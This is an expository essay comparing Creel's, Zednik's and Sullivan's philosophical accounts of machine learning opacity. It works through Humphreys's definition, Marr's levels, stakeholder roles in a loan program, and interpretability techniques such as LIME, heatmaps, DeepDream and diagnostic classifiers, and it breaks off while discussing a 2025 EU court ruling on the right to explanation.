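# Three philosophical accounts of machine learning opacity: Creel, Zednik and Sullivan

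## What it means for a machine learning system to be opaque

In machine learning, a computer system adjusts itself to examples instead of following rules that a person wrote. Many of these systems are opaque, meaning that the people who use them, and often the people who built them, do not know enough to explain why a given input leads to a given output. A system is transparent to people who have that knowledge or can get it. Kathleen Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, distinguishes three kinds of knowledge that people can have about a computing system. Carlos Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, asks who needs to know what, since an engineer and a loan applicant want different explanations of the same program. Emily Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, asks whether scientists must understand a model before they can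 use it to understand the world.

Zednik points out that people hesitate to hand control to machines whose workings they do not understand, that engineers struggle to repair such machines, and that regulators cannot easily tell whether the machines treat personal data fairly. Creel adds that in science, an opaque system makes it harder to explain a result and to notice when it is an error.

The three papers were written at nearly the same time, although they were printed in 2020, 2021 and 2022. Zednik circulated a first preprint of *Solving the Black Box Problem* in March 2019, and *Philosophy & Technology* published the article online on 20 December of that year and in print in June 2021. Sullivan posted a manuscript in August 2019, after the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* had accepted it, and the journal printed it in March 2022. Creel's preprint dates from November 2019,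 when it was already forthcoming in *Philosophy of Science*. In their preprints Creel and Zednik cite neither of the other two papers, and Sullivan's published article cites neither Creel nor Zednik. But all three had read some of the same earlier work, above all Paul Humphreys on computer simulation and Jenna Burrell on machine learning, so their points of agreement are not wholly independent.

### How a network gets its weights

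The standard example of an opaque system is the deep neural network, a layered model whose numerical weights are learned from data rather than set by a programmer. As Sullivan describes the structure, an input layer holds numbers representing the case at hand. Each node in the next layer multiplies every incoming number by the weight on its connection, adds up the results (sometimes with a constant), and passes the sum through a non-linear function. A common choice is the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^−z), which maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1. The result becomes an input to the following layer, and the process repeats through the "hidden" layers to the output.

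A toy network with a single node estimates how likely a borrower is to default. It has two inputs, both scaled between 0 and 1: income, here 0.5, and existing debt, here 0.8. Training usually starts from random weights, say 0.2 for income and −0.1 for debt. The weighted sum is 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.02, which the sigmoid turns into 0.505, roughly even odds. But according to the records this borrower did default, so the right answer was 1 and the error is 0.495. Gradient descent, a standard training rule, then moves each weight in the direction that reduces the error. In this network, the change in each weight equals the error times that weight's input times a step size, here 1. The income weight rises by about 0.25, to 0.45, and the debt weight by about 0.40, to 0.30. For the same borrower, the network now outputs 0.61.

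The income weight went up, as if a higher income made default more likely. Nobody intended that, and other borrowers in the data will probably push it back down. The final weights are the result of a great many such small adjustments. In a network with hidden layers, the program must first compute how much each weight in the earlier layers contributed to the error, which is called backpropagation, and then it adjusts the weights as before. Developers afterwards test the network on cases that were not in the training data. To keep it from fitting quirks of the training data, they may also switch off some connections at random during training, so that, as Sullivan notes, they do not know which weights are in use on a given pass.

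Creel warns against confusing the learning algorithm with the learned procedure. The learning algorithm is the rule for adjusting the weights, which its makers chose and can write down in a few lines. The learned procedure is whatever the trained network does to turn a new input into an output. In Zednik's account, developers choose the type of network, the learning algorithm and the training data, but they do not normally choose the final values of the weights, and to that extent they do not decide how the network solves its problem.

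Opacity is hardly a problem in very small networks. The perceptron, a simple network from 1958, returns 1 when a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. If it has two inputs, each 1 for yes or 0 for no, with weights of 1 and a threshold of 1.5, anyone can see that it returns 1 only when both inputs are yes. According to Sullivan, a deep network with hundreds of layers may have hundreds of millions of adjustable weights. Nobody can tell what such a network computes by reading its weights.

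A machine learning system can be opaque even to someone who knows all its weights. Developers can usually look up every weight, as Zednik observes, yet they are often the first to ask for an explanation. Creel grants that a patient person with the weights and an input image could trace the response of each artificial neuron in a smaller network and predict the final classification, but adds that this person would still not see why the network classifies well or how much each neuron contributed. The weights interact, so changing one may transform the output or make no visible difference. Networks also often learn abstract features of their data that do not correspond to any single weight.

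### Humphreys's definition

Creel, Zednik and Sullivan all start from a definition in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys 2009), an article about simulation in the sciences. Humphreys defines a process as opaque relative to a person X at a time t if and only if the process has some epistemically relevant element that X does not know at t. Humphreys does not spell out what an "epistemically relevant element" is, but Zednik does. For Zednik, an element might be a step in turning inputs into outputs, or a momentary change in the state of the system. It is epistemically relevant if the person can know it and can cite it to explain some other element or the output as a whole.

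Zednik draws two consequences from the definition. The first is that opacity is relative to a person, so no system is opaque in itself. The lending program may be opaque to the applicant and much less so to the engineer who maintains it. Since the definition also mentions a time, the same program can be opaque to the engineer at first and transparent later, without any change to the program. The second consequence is that opacity concerns knowledge. Nothing in the hardware usually prevents people from looking inside, and "black box" is a metaphor for what somebody does not know.

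Humphreys's notion of opacity also applies outside computing. An essay on the blog Crooked Timber (2026), which still uses the notion, points out that many of our own brain processes are opaque to us even where we can track their inputs and outputs.

Taken literally, the definition is very demanding, because a single missing element is enough for opacity. Sullivan softens it by speaking of the *extent* to which a model's process is inaccessible to scientists. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, agrees that simulations are opaque because they involve so many computations, but objects that a definition like Humphreys's is too narrow to capture their opacity. The person who has traced every neuron and still cannot say why the network works seems to be an example of opacity that the definition misses, since there seems to be no step left to learn. Zednik's gloss offers a way to keep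 the definition, however. If the only elements that count are those a person can use in an explanation, then the individual weights may be the wrong elements, and a person who knows all of them can still lack the relevant ones. Much of the disagreement between later accounts is about which elements are relevant.

Humphreys also defined a stronger condition, essential opacity. A process is essentially opaque to a person when that person cannot know all the relevant elements. The impossibility is practical rather than logical, since it depends on limits of time, money and computing power. Creel mentions computer-aided proofs that split into thousands of cases. Someone could in principle print the cases and check them line by line, but for a long enough program this would take longer than a human lifetime. Because the limits are practical, they can change. Zednik expects better methods of analysis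 to reduce what people cannot know, but allows that some systems may stay opaque regardless.

The definition covers ignorance from any cause, and Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) distinguishes three. A company may keep its code secret, or a person may lack the technical training to follow code that is open to all. The third cause is a mismatch between mathematical optimisation in many dimensions and "the demands of human-scale reasoning", which produces opacity even when the code is open and the reader has the training. The blog essay *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* identifies this third kind of opacity as a variant of Humphreys's notion.

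Training a network means searching a space, with one dimension for each weight, for a point where the error is small. Nothing in the search favours a solution that a person could put into words. A bank clerk who turns down a loan can give two or three reasons, whereas a network may have added up thousands of slight influences, none of which would count as a reason by itself. As Creel puts it, the information that suffices for the machine's classification can be fully available and still explain little to us. Disclosure removes secrecy and teaching makes up for a lack of training, but neither does much about this mismatch between the network's calculations and human reasoning. Creel therefore sets aside opacity caused by secrecy or lack of training and deals only with opacity that "vexes skilled and knowledgeable creators and users". Zednik also includes bank tellers, applicants and regulators.

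### Marr's levels, heatmaps, LIME and two kinds of explanation

Creel and Zednik both draw on the vision scientist David Marr, whose book *Vision* (1982) set out three levels at which one can explain any information-processing system. Marr illustrated them with a supermarket cash register. The *computational* level concerns what the machine does and why that is appropriate. A register adds rather than multiplies because addition fits the way shops settle bills: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference to the total, and paying for the goods in two piles costs the same as paying for them all at once. The *algorithmic* level concerns how the machine represents numbers and which steps it takes to add them. One register might work on decimal digits from right to left and carry the tens, while another might use binary. The *implementational* level concerns the physical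 parts that carry out the steps, such as toothed wheels or transistors.

Understanding a system at one level does not mean understanding it at the others. A cashier knows that the register adds but may not know how. Developers can usually say what they trained a network to do and which chips it runs on, but they don't understand the procedure it learned.

Computer scientists have built tools to recover some of what is missing. One of these, the heatmap, marks the parts of an input that contributed most to an output, for example by colouring the pixels of an image. Layer-wise relevance propagation is one way to make a heatmap. It works backwards from the output, dividing responsibility among the nodes of each earlier layer according to their activity and weights, until every pixel has a share. The toy network has only one layer to go through. After the training step, income contributes 0.45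 × 0.5 = 0.225 to the sum and debt contributes 0.30 × 0.8 = 0.24, so a heatmap would colour the two almost equally. Sullivan discusses such maps as "saliency maps". They show which pixels mattered, but the viewer has to judge what it was about them that mattered. Zednik cautions that this works only where the highlighted pixels look like something a person can recognise.

Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. To explain one decision, LIME generates many slightly altered copies of the input, such as the same borrower with a little more income or a little less debt, and records the system's output for each. It then fits a simple linear model, a weighted sum with only a few terms, to those results, counting the closest copies most. The terms with the largest weights serve as the explanation. The method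 is "model-agnostic" because it needs only inputs and outputs, so it works on any kind of classifier. It is "local" because the linear model matches the system well near the original input but less well further away. The linear model describes the system's behaviour near one case without reproducing the steps that led to the decision, and whether such a description counts as transparency is open to argument.

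Heatmaps and LIME are ways of explaining a system, but scientists who use a model generally want to explain the part of the world it represents. For this, Sullivan relies on the distinction in philosophy of science between how-possibly and how-actually explanations. A how-possibly explanation describes a way something could have come about, without evidence that it happened that way. A how-actually explanation describes how it did come about. Suppose a house burns down. "A short circuit in the kitchen could have done it" is a how-possibly explanation, and a useful one if people had doubted that the fire could start indoors. It becomes a how-actually explanation when investigators find the melted wiring and rule out the stove. They have added evidence that ties the same explanation to this particular fire, without needing a more detailed theory of electricity.

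## Creel: three kinds of knowledge about a computing system

Creel replies to philosophers who thought scientists should stop expecting to understand their most complex computer models. In *Extending Ourselves* (2004), Humphreys called a process transparent when people can break it into steps from input to output and find each step acceptable, both alone and in combination with the others. In many simulations, nobody can inspect most of the steps. Where that is unavoidable, Humphreys wrote, "we must abandon the insistence on epistemic transparency" and improve the models by trial and error.

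The philosophers Lenhard and Winsberg (2010), in *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism*, were just as pessimistic about global climate models, which join sub-models of the atmosphere, oceans, ice, clouds and vegetation. They considered it "either extremely difficult or even impossible" to tell how much each sub-model contributes to what the whole model gets right or wrong. O'Loughlin (2023), in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, sets out their reasons. The sub-models act on one another throughout a run, so the effect of a new cloud module depends on the chemistry and vegetation modules. Programmers also add makeshift fixes that later parts of the model come to depend on.

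O'Loughlin thinks this goes too far, because climate scientists do trace errors to their sources. At the National Center for Atmospheric Research in the United States, a model produced surface temperatures that were too high after scientists gave it new emissions data. They ran it nearly 300 times in different configurations and identified the cloud components as the main cause. Lenhard and Winsberg could answer that the cloud components had this effect only in combination with the rest of the model, and that nobody has measured exactly how much they contributed to the error. But as O'Loughlin points out, that answer would rule out every diagnosis in advance. The scientists learned something useful about their model without understanding all of it. This is the kind of partial knowledge Creel hopes for.

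### Why Creel still wants transparency

Creel first observes that people who work with opaque systems are unhappy about them. Detectors at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, register about 600 million collisions a second, and software discards all but about 100. Some physicists described a plan to use deep learning for the sorting as "a nightmare", because they would no longer be able to check why it kept one collision and discarded another.

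Creel adds two arguments that people have good reason to want transparency, beyond the fact that they do want it. One starts from a leading view in philosophy of science, that to explain something is to describe its mechanism, meaning its parts and how they interact to produce the result. Someone who sees only a system's inputs and outputs cannot identify its parts, and so cannot give a mechanistic explanation of what it does. This argument has force only for those who accept the mechanistic view or something close to it.

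The other argument concerns artifacts, which are results or behaviours that the designers did not expect or want, caused by a fault in the system or its data. Scientists can often check a large computation only with another computation. If they can see how the program reached its result, they are more likely to notice that something went wrong.

### The algorithm, the code and the run

Creel proposes that "transparency" covers three kinds of knowledge, and that a person can have one without the others. *Functional transparency* is knowledge of which algorithm a system carries out, meaning the high-level rules it uses to turn inputs into outputs. An algorithm is more abstract than a program, since programmers can write the same sorting algorithm in many languages.

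People can lack functional transparency even when humans wrote every line of code. Creel's example is the climate model with its makeshift fixes, which programmers call kludges. A kludge makes the model work, but for no principled reason. A programmer cannot say, for instance, that it improves the cloud module by representing raindrops more accurately. Kludges may therefore make what a model computes differ from its written description. Mann, Crook and colleagues (2023) add in *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems* that kludges often accumulate when many people work on the same software, so they can easily lose track of what a kludge is for. According to *Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity* (2018), kludging is to some extent inevitable in complex simulations, so better discipline would not remove every kludge.

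*Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code implements the algorithm, which takes more than being able to read the code. Creel describes a programmer who calls a ready-made Python function for integration. The function accepts the data and returns a number, but it handles the data differently than the programmer assumed. No error message appears, and the programmer's own lines look correct.

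In a similar case from cosmology, scientists on the Dark Energy Survey computed the same model with two standard software packages, CLASS (written in C) and CAMB (written in Fortran). The comparison "uncovered actual coding errors" that cosmologists had not known about, and the scientists had to check details such as the accuracy of integration before the packages agreed. Creel uses the case to show how errors can go unnoticed in code that people do not fully understand. The case also shows that people can detect an artifact without transparency, because anyone can compare the outputs of two black boxes. The scientists then needed structural knowledge to find and correct the faulty code.

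*Run transparency* is knowledge of how the program ran on one occasion, with its actual hardware and data. For example, balloons carry telescopes high into the atmosphere to measure the faint radiation left over from the early universe. At that height, cosmic rays can hit the electronics and flip a stored 0 to a 1, which can make the result wrong even if the algorithm and code are correct. Engineers therefore use circuits that resist such flips and can detect and repair those that occur.

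Creel's other example is software that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, which courts have used in bail and sentencing decisions. Some of these programs count prior arrests. If the police arrest members of one racial group more often for the same conduct, members of that group will get higher scores, and neither the algorithm nor the code will show why. A complete record of the computation would contain the number of arrests but nothing about how the police came to make them. Creel therefore includes knowledge of how people collected the data in run transparency, which stretches the idea of a run somewhat by extending it well beyond what happened inside the machine.

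The scheme borrows from Marr's three levels of explanation, but Creel claims a resemblance for only two of the three forms, between functional transparency and Marr's algorithmic level and between run transparency and his hardware level. *Contextual Trust* (2023) overstates the parallel by describing all three forms as mirroring Marr's levels.

### Following every step

Humphreys expected people who could follow a computation step by step to come to understand it as a whole. Creel disagrees. For example, a very small program takes a whole number n and adds up the first n odd numbers. Given 4, it computes 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 and returns 16. A person can check each addition without noticing that the program always returns the square of n.

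Humphreys sometimes blames opacity on speed, but Creel replies that people can study the code and its logs after the program has finished. The length of the computation is a more serious obstacle. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton therefore proposed that a model is transparent if a person can work through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time. Creel objects that a model may meet this standard for one prediction and not for the next. A huge program might respond to a faulty input by printing an error message at once, which is easy to follow but does not make the program as a whole transparent.

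Requiring people to follow every path does not help either, because the possible inputs are endless. To know that they had covered every path, people would already need a map of the program's parts and how they interact. For Creel, this map is what matters for structural transparency. In *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, Greif gives another reason why the smallest steps are uninformative. Computers model quite different things with the same few basic operations, so the operations alone do not reveal what a model represents.

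Creel concludes that the three forms are independent, and that Humphreys "does not get two transparencies for the price of one". This is convincing for most combinations. Someone who knows the algorithm may not know the code, because many different programs can implement the same algorithm. Someone who knows both may not know that a bit has flipped, and an engineer who finds the flipped bit may not know what the program was for.

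It is harder to see how anyone could have structural transparency without functional transparency. If structural transparency means knowing how the code implements an algorithm, it seems to require knowing which algorithm that is. The person who checks the additions is not a counterexample, because following the steps is not enough for structural transparency by Creel's standard. A climate model full of kludges comes closer to being one, because its developers might know what each kludge changes and how the patched parts interact but still be unable to state any general rule that the model follows.

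### LIME and the dumbbells

Creel tests the scheme on two methods that computer scientists use to make neural networks less opaque. The first is LIME, which fits a simple weighted sum to a system's behaviour near one input. Suppose a network diagnoses a patient with flu after weighing hundreds or thousands of tiny factors. LIME gives the doctor a short list of factors that counted for flu: sneezing, headache and the absence of fatigue. Creel says this provides partial functional transparency, because it describes at a high level how the system handled this patient. It provides no structural or run transparency.

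Creel admits that the network never builds LIME's linear model, so it is unclear whether the doctor learns anything about the network's algorithm. The odd-number program has the same problem. It returns 81 for 9, 100 for 10 and 121 for 11, and near 10 a straight line, roughly 20n − 100, matches it to within 1. But the program never multiplies anything by 20, and when n is 20 the line gives 300 while the program returns 400. A different program, which multiplies n by itself, would produce the same line. LIME's line therefore cannot be used to determine which of the two algorithms is running, which is the knowledge that functional transparency was supposed to be.

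The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has made a similar complaint about such methods in general. According to Doboszewski and Elder (2026) in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, her complaint is that the simpler model gives only a how-possibly explanation of the black box. Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparency as Answerability*, warn that an explanation can satisfy the person who receives it without reflecting how the system decided.

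LIME does show how the output would change if the input were slightly different, which can be valuable. In Creel's example, a doctor who learns that a system relies on toe injuries to predict short-sightedness has good reason to suspect a fault. Creel could say that functional transparency comes in degrees and that LIME provides a low degree of it. A person could then have some functional transparency while knowing nothing about the steps the system takes, which would make the definition much weaker than "knowing which algorithm the program instantiates".

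In Google's *Inceptionism* (2015), Creel's second test case, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka wanted to find out what an image classifier had learned. They kept the network's weights fixed and changed an image, the reverse of what happens in training. They began with random noise and gradually adjusted it towards something the network would classify as, say, a banana, while requiring neighbouring pixels to be related as they are in photographs. Google later released the code as DeepDream (Olah and Satyanarayan 2018, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*).

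When Mordvintsev and colleagues tried this with dumbbells, the images showed dumbbells with muscular arms attached. They took the arms for a mistake and suggested that the training pictures may never have shown a dumbbell without someone holding it. Creel notes that calling the arms an artifact involves a judgement about what dumbbells are. People make dumbbells for lifting, so one could argue that an arm belongs in the picture. Creel also explains that engineers would usually fix the problem by retraining the network with pictures of dumbbells without arms, because many neurons respond to arms and dumbbells in overlapping ways and it is hard to tell which to change.

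Creel classifies this as run transparency because the images revealed a feature of the training data. This is surprising, because the images show which patterns the trained network responds to, which is knowledge of the learned procedure. They do not record how the network handled an actual photograph in a particular run. Computer scientists usually describe the technique as a way to study what the network has learned. A tutorial from TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library, says that DeepDream "visualizes the patterns learned by a neural network", and *Feature Visualization* (2017) presents the general method as a way to find out what a network, or a part of it, responds to.

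Creel's classification makes more sense if training counts as a run, with the photographs as its input. Even so, the dumbbell images are only indirect evidence about the photographs. Arms might have helped the network tell dumbbells from other objects even if some of the photographs showed dumbbells without arms. Someone would have to look through the photographs to find out whether any did.

The learning algorithm and the learned procedure are both algorithms. Creel says in a footnote that functional transparency can refer to either, and invites others to subdivide the three forms of transparency. The distinction matters because knowing the learning algorithm does not make the training process comprehensible. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) argues that how a network learns stays opaque even to people with full access to the learning mechanism.

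### Where later writers put neural networks

Creel and Duede disagree about which forms of transparency deep neural networks lack. Creel says they lack functional transparency, but allows that people can know how the code carries out the algorithm, in the sense that a person can trace every artificial neuron in a smaller network. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede 2022) says that deep neural networks lack structural transparency as well, because nobody knows which algorithm the network has learned, so nobody knows how its weights carry it out. Duede's reading fits Creel's definition of structural transparency better than Creel's own verdict does, since Creel insists elsewhere that tracing steps is not enough. But it also makes structural transparency depend on functional transparency, which Creel denies.

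Brännström and colleagues also use the labels differently. They apply "structural" to what people can learn from a model of a whole decision process, and note that this is often closer to Creel's functional transparency.

Duede also questions whether scientists need transparency as much as Creel thinks. Mathematicians suspected a link between the geometry of knots and a number called the signature, which comes from algebra. They trained a network to predict the signature from geometric measurements, and it was right about 78 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance. This encouraged them to look for a theorem. The proof of a theorem does not depend on how the network works, so the network's opacity did no harm. However, the mathematicians also calculated which measurements mattered most to the network's predictions, and three stood out, which guided their search. This is the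 same kind of partial knowledge that Creel finds in LIME, and it helped with discovery although it played no part in justifying the theorem.

Doboszewski and Elder apply the scheme to PRIMO, a machine learning method for making images of black holes. The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio dishes around the world, but its data have large gaps because there are few dishes. PRIMO fills the gaps using 30,720 simulated snapshots of black holes and the hot gas around them. It extracts the patterns that recur in the snapshots and searches for the combination that best fits the telescope's data. Researchers used PRIMO to produce an image of the black hole in the galaxy M87 that was twice as sharp as the famous one from 2019.

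Doboszewski and Elder introduce all three of Creel's forms but explicitly use only the structural one. PRIMO does not currently rely on a deep neural network, and they say it would be more opaque in how its code carries out the algorithm if it did. Like Duede, then, they think deep networks lack structural transparency.

Their main worry about PRIMO concerns the simulations instead. For Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, no available simulation satisfies all eleven observational constraints. Astronomers cannot tell whether the physics, the numerical methods or one of the measurements is at fault. If PRIMO learned from these simulations, its image of Sagittarius A* could contain their errors. M87 is less of a concern, because some simulations reproduce what astronomers observe there.

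This worry resembles Creel's example of the arrest records, though Doboszewski and Elder do not connect it with run transparency. In both cases people may understand the program well and still be misled because they know too little about the data that went into it.

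## Zednik: different people need different explanations

While Creel sorts the kinds of knowledge people can have about a system, Zednik starts with the people. If a system is opaque only relative to somebody, as Humphreys's definition implies, then nobody can make it transparent to everyone once and for all. People deal with the same system for different purposes, and each purpose requires different knowledge. Zednik therefore thinks it may be better to speak of "many Black Box Problems". An engineer might explain an output by citing the state of a memory chip, a string of binary digits or the goal that the string represents. All three can be correct, but they are not equally useful to a given person.

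This gives Zednik a practical standard for explanations. According to the abstract of the published article, good answers "allow these stakeholders to perform their roles". Applying this standard requires knowing what the roles are.

### Six roles around one loan program

Zednik takes the roles from *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018), a workshop paper by Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, computer scientists at IBM and Cardiff University. He develops one of the paper's examples, a program that estimates how risky it would be for a bank to lend to an applicant. The program learned from previous applicants' personal data, such as income, age and address, and from whether they repaid on time. For a new applicant, it returns a number, such as 0.794.

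| Role | At the bank | What this person has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The teller who enters the application | That the program expects a date of birth as YYYYMMDD and not as DDMMYYYY |
| Executor | The back-office employee who decides on the loan | That 0.794 means a fairly high risk |
| Decision-subject | The applicant | Which factors contributed to the decision |
| Data-subject | A previous applicant | Which of their personal data the training set contains |
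| Creator | The engineer who builds or maintains the program | Which internal variables connect the inputs to the output |
| Examiner | The regulator or lawyer who checks the program | Whether the program links a foreign place of birth to high risk |

One person can have several roles. A driver who plans a route with a phone app is its operator, executor and decision-subject. It can also be unclear who has which role. In the case of a program that advises a doctor on treatment, Tomsett and colleagues were unsure whether to call the doctor or the patient the executor, because the doctor acts on the program's advice but the patient ultimately chooses the treatment.

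People in different roles may also want incompatible things. An applicant would like to know how to lower their risk score, while the lender may fear that applicants who know this will game the program. Zednik's standard specifies what the applicant needs to know, but not whether the lender has to provide it.

### What, why, how and where

Zednik turns Marr's three levels of explanation into four questions.

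People who ask *what* a system does want a description of its behaviour. The full answer is a function f that maps each possible input state to an output state. For the loan program, f gives the value of the variable RISK for every combination of values of INCOME, D.O.B. and HOME_ADDRESS. These values are states of the machine, and someone could list them without knowing they have anything to do with money.

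People who ask *why* the system does this want to know how its behaviour relates to the world. Zednik writes f′ for a regularity in the environment, such as a tendency of people with low incomes to miss payments. If the program returns 0.794 when the teller enters an income of 18,000, the function f connects those two numbers, while f′ connects having a low income with missing payments. Answering their question requires showing that f tracks f′.

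The answer to the question *how* is the learned procedure, which consists of intermediate states, s₁ to sₙ, and the transitions that lead from the input through these states to the output. A list of weights would rarely be a useful answer. Zednik imagines that the loan program has developed categories that nobody programmed, one of which roughly corresponds to being foolhardy. An applicant who once fell for a Ponzi scheme might look unremarkable to a bank employee but still end up in that category. An engineer who wants to change such decisions would need to know that the category exists and how it affects the output.

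Finally, people can ask *where* the states and transitions occur, meaning which physical components, p₁ to pₘ, realise them. This may not matter much for a program on ordinary hardware, but some self-driving cars process images on chips built for neural networks. After a fatal crash, investigators may have to recover data from a car that no longer runs, so they need to know which component held the data.

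Zednik assigns *what* questions to operators, *how* and *where* questions to creators, and *why* questions to executors, examiners, data-subjects and decision-subjects. But creators also need to know what their system does before they can improve it, and data-subjects may ask where in the world a company stores their data, since privacy laws differ between countries.

People in four of the six roles don't need to know how the machine works inside. Zednik says they should be "looking out" at the environment, and illustrates this with an old and probably apocryphal story about a network trained to tell friendly tanks from enemy tanks. In the training photographs, all the friendly tanks stood in sunshine and all the enemy tanks stood under clouds, so the network used the weather to label them correctly. A commander deciding whether to fire needs to know that the network relies on the weather,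 and would gain little from also knowing how it calculates brightness.

However, nobody could discover this by studying the photographs alone. Both the tanks and the weather matched the labels perfectly, so the network might have learned either regularity. To find out which one it learned, someone has to investigate the network, for example by showing it a friendly tank on a cloudy day. "Looking out" therefore describes what the answer is about better than it describes how to find it.

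### Three techniques

Zednik uses the four questions to evaluate techniques that were current in 2018. The first technique is layer-wise relevance propagation, which produces heatmaps. Zednik treats a heatmap as a detailed answer to a *what* question, because it shows which elements of the input f depends on most. If the RISK value looks absurdly high, an operator can first check the entries that contributed most to it. A date of birth in the wrong format is a more likely cause than a misspelt surname. Creators can save memory by discarding parts of an image that have little effect on the output. Hackers can use the same heatmap to find small changes to the input that produce a very wrong output.

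A heatmap can also answer a *why* question if people can recognise something in the highlighted elements. In Zednik's example of a network that classifies handwritten digits, the pixels that contributed most to the output "2" together resemble a 2. This suggests that the network returns "2" because the image shows a 2. For the tank network, the highlighted pixels would probably resemble clouds. When people cannot recognise anything in the heatmap, Zednik suggests trying LIME, but warns that its simple model may misrepresent the system.

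For *how* questions, Zednik turns to feature detectors. A unit in a network, or a small group of units, is a detector for trees if it responds reliably to trees, no other units respond to them in the same way, and it has a significant influence on the output. In 2018, David Bau and colleagues looked for such units in networks that generate realistic images, for instance of churches and their surroundings. Switching off the units for trees removed trees from the images, and activating them added trees, without reducing image quality. They also removed unwanted textures by switching off the units responsible for them. Creators want this sort of control. If the units were concentrated in particular parts of a specialised chip, finding them would also answer a *where* question.

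The method fails when a network spreads information over many units. Zednik recommends diagnostic classifiers for such cases. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema developed these in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process* (2017) for networks that read a sequence one symbol at a time. They trained small networks, with 15 hidden units, to work out sums with nested brackets, such as 5−((2−3)+7). The networks did this well, and the researchers wanted to know how.

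They considered two strategies. On the recursive strategy, the network calculates each bracket separately and stores the unfinished results until it needs them. On the cumulative strategy, it keeps one running total and adds or subtracts each number as soon as it appears. It has to track which signs the brackets reverse, but it doesn't have to store earlier results. In the example, the minus sign before the outer bracket turns "minus 3" into "plus 3" and "plus 7" into "minus 7".

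| Last symbol read | Recursive: result so far in the current bracket | Cumulative: running total |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | −1 | 6 |
| 7 | 6 | −1 |
| Final bracket | −1 | −1 |

Both strategies return −1, and they agree on every other sum. Someone could therefore know f completely without knowing which strategy the network follows. The strategies differ only in their intermediate results. After reading the 3, a recursive network should hold −1 and a cumulative one should hold 6.

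A diagnostic classifier is a second network that takes the first network's hidden activations as input and is trained to recover the value a strategy predicts for each moment. Hupkes and colleagues found that the activations fitted the cumulative strategy better. This also helped explain why the network could handle longer sums than those it was trained on, and why it became slightly less accurate as the sums grew longer.

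Zednik sees two weaknesses in this method. Researchers must already have a good idea of which programs the network might be running, and it is unclear how they could use the classifier's output to change what the network does. The second weakness also makes the evidence less conclusive, because a classifier can detect a running total in the activations even if the network doesn't use it. Bau and colleagues had better evidence on this point, because they changed the units and saw the images change.

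Researchers have since searched for intermediate states in much larger systems and intervened on them. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic studied how one of its commercial language models completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Before the model produced "Austin", features representing Texas became active. When the researchers replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". In Zednik's terms, they had found an intermediate state and shown that the output depends on it. But their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, leaving many *how* questions about such models unanswered.

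### Does a role determine a question?

All three of Zednik's techniques work best when a network's features correspond to something people can recognise. The foolhardy applicant is a convenient example because English has a word for that category, but a real loan program might rely on a category that matches no human concept. Zednik points out that cognitive scientists often explain behaviour with mathematical models that have no everyday interpretation, and suggests that computer scientists could do the same. Such models might satisfy creators, who could use them to predict and change the system. They are much less helpful for the four roles that Zednik matches with *why*, because answering a *why* question requires citing recognisable features of the environment.

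Zednik responds that society already trusts scientists to know things that laypeople cannot. When only specialists can explain a decision, an expert witness could testify in court to help protect the rights of a person who cannot understand the explanation. This may well protect the applicant, but the program would still be opaque to them by Zednik's own definition, because they would know no more about it than before.

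Another difficulty is that people in the same role differ in background knowledge, training and preferences, which affect the explanations they can use. Zednik acknowledges this but sets it aside. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) argues that frameworks based on roles are too coarse, treat roles as fairly fixed, and confuse what people need with how much they know. For instance, an auditor might want to examine a model feature by feature, as an engineer would, without having an engineer's training.

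In the main discussion of his 2019 preprint, Zednik says that examiners ask *why*, but in the conclusion he groups them with creators, who ask *how*. Either can be right. A regulator who suspects discrimination may only need to learn that the program associates foreign birth with risk. If the program never receives the place of birth but reconstructs it from the address and other data, the regulator may have to find out how it combines those data. The task seems to determine which question a person needs to ask more than the role does. Zednik could accept this without giving up the four questions.

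Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders*, makes two further objections. One is that the six roles leave out ethicists, policy-makers and social scientists. This objection is not very damaging, because Tomsett and colleagues count anyone who audits or investigates a system as an examiner, which could include many of these people.

Kasirzadeh's other objection is more serious. Zednik considers only what people need to know, but people also judge explanations by social and ethical values. In Kasirzadeh's example, a hiring program rejects a competent candidate called Nora. A heatmap might show which parts of her CV counted against her, but it would give her no reason to trust the prediction. She might also want to know whether the training data included enough different people, or whether the designers should have measured other things about her. Zednik's *why* question covers the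 regularities in the training data, but not whether the designers chose the right data.

### The right to explanation in court

Zednik also applies the four questions to law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since May 2018, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. Zednik reads this as a right to answers about *why* but not about *what* or *how*. A rejected applicant may learn that a low income led to the rejection, but not how the program represents income or calculates the result. Zednik finds this limit compelling because people's personal data belong to them, while the structures and processes that a company uses to handle the data belong to the company. At the time, legal scholars disagreed about whether the regulation contained any right to explanation.

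The Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed that it does in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer known as CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The score it sent her indicated very good credit.

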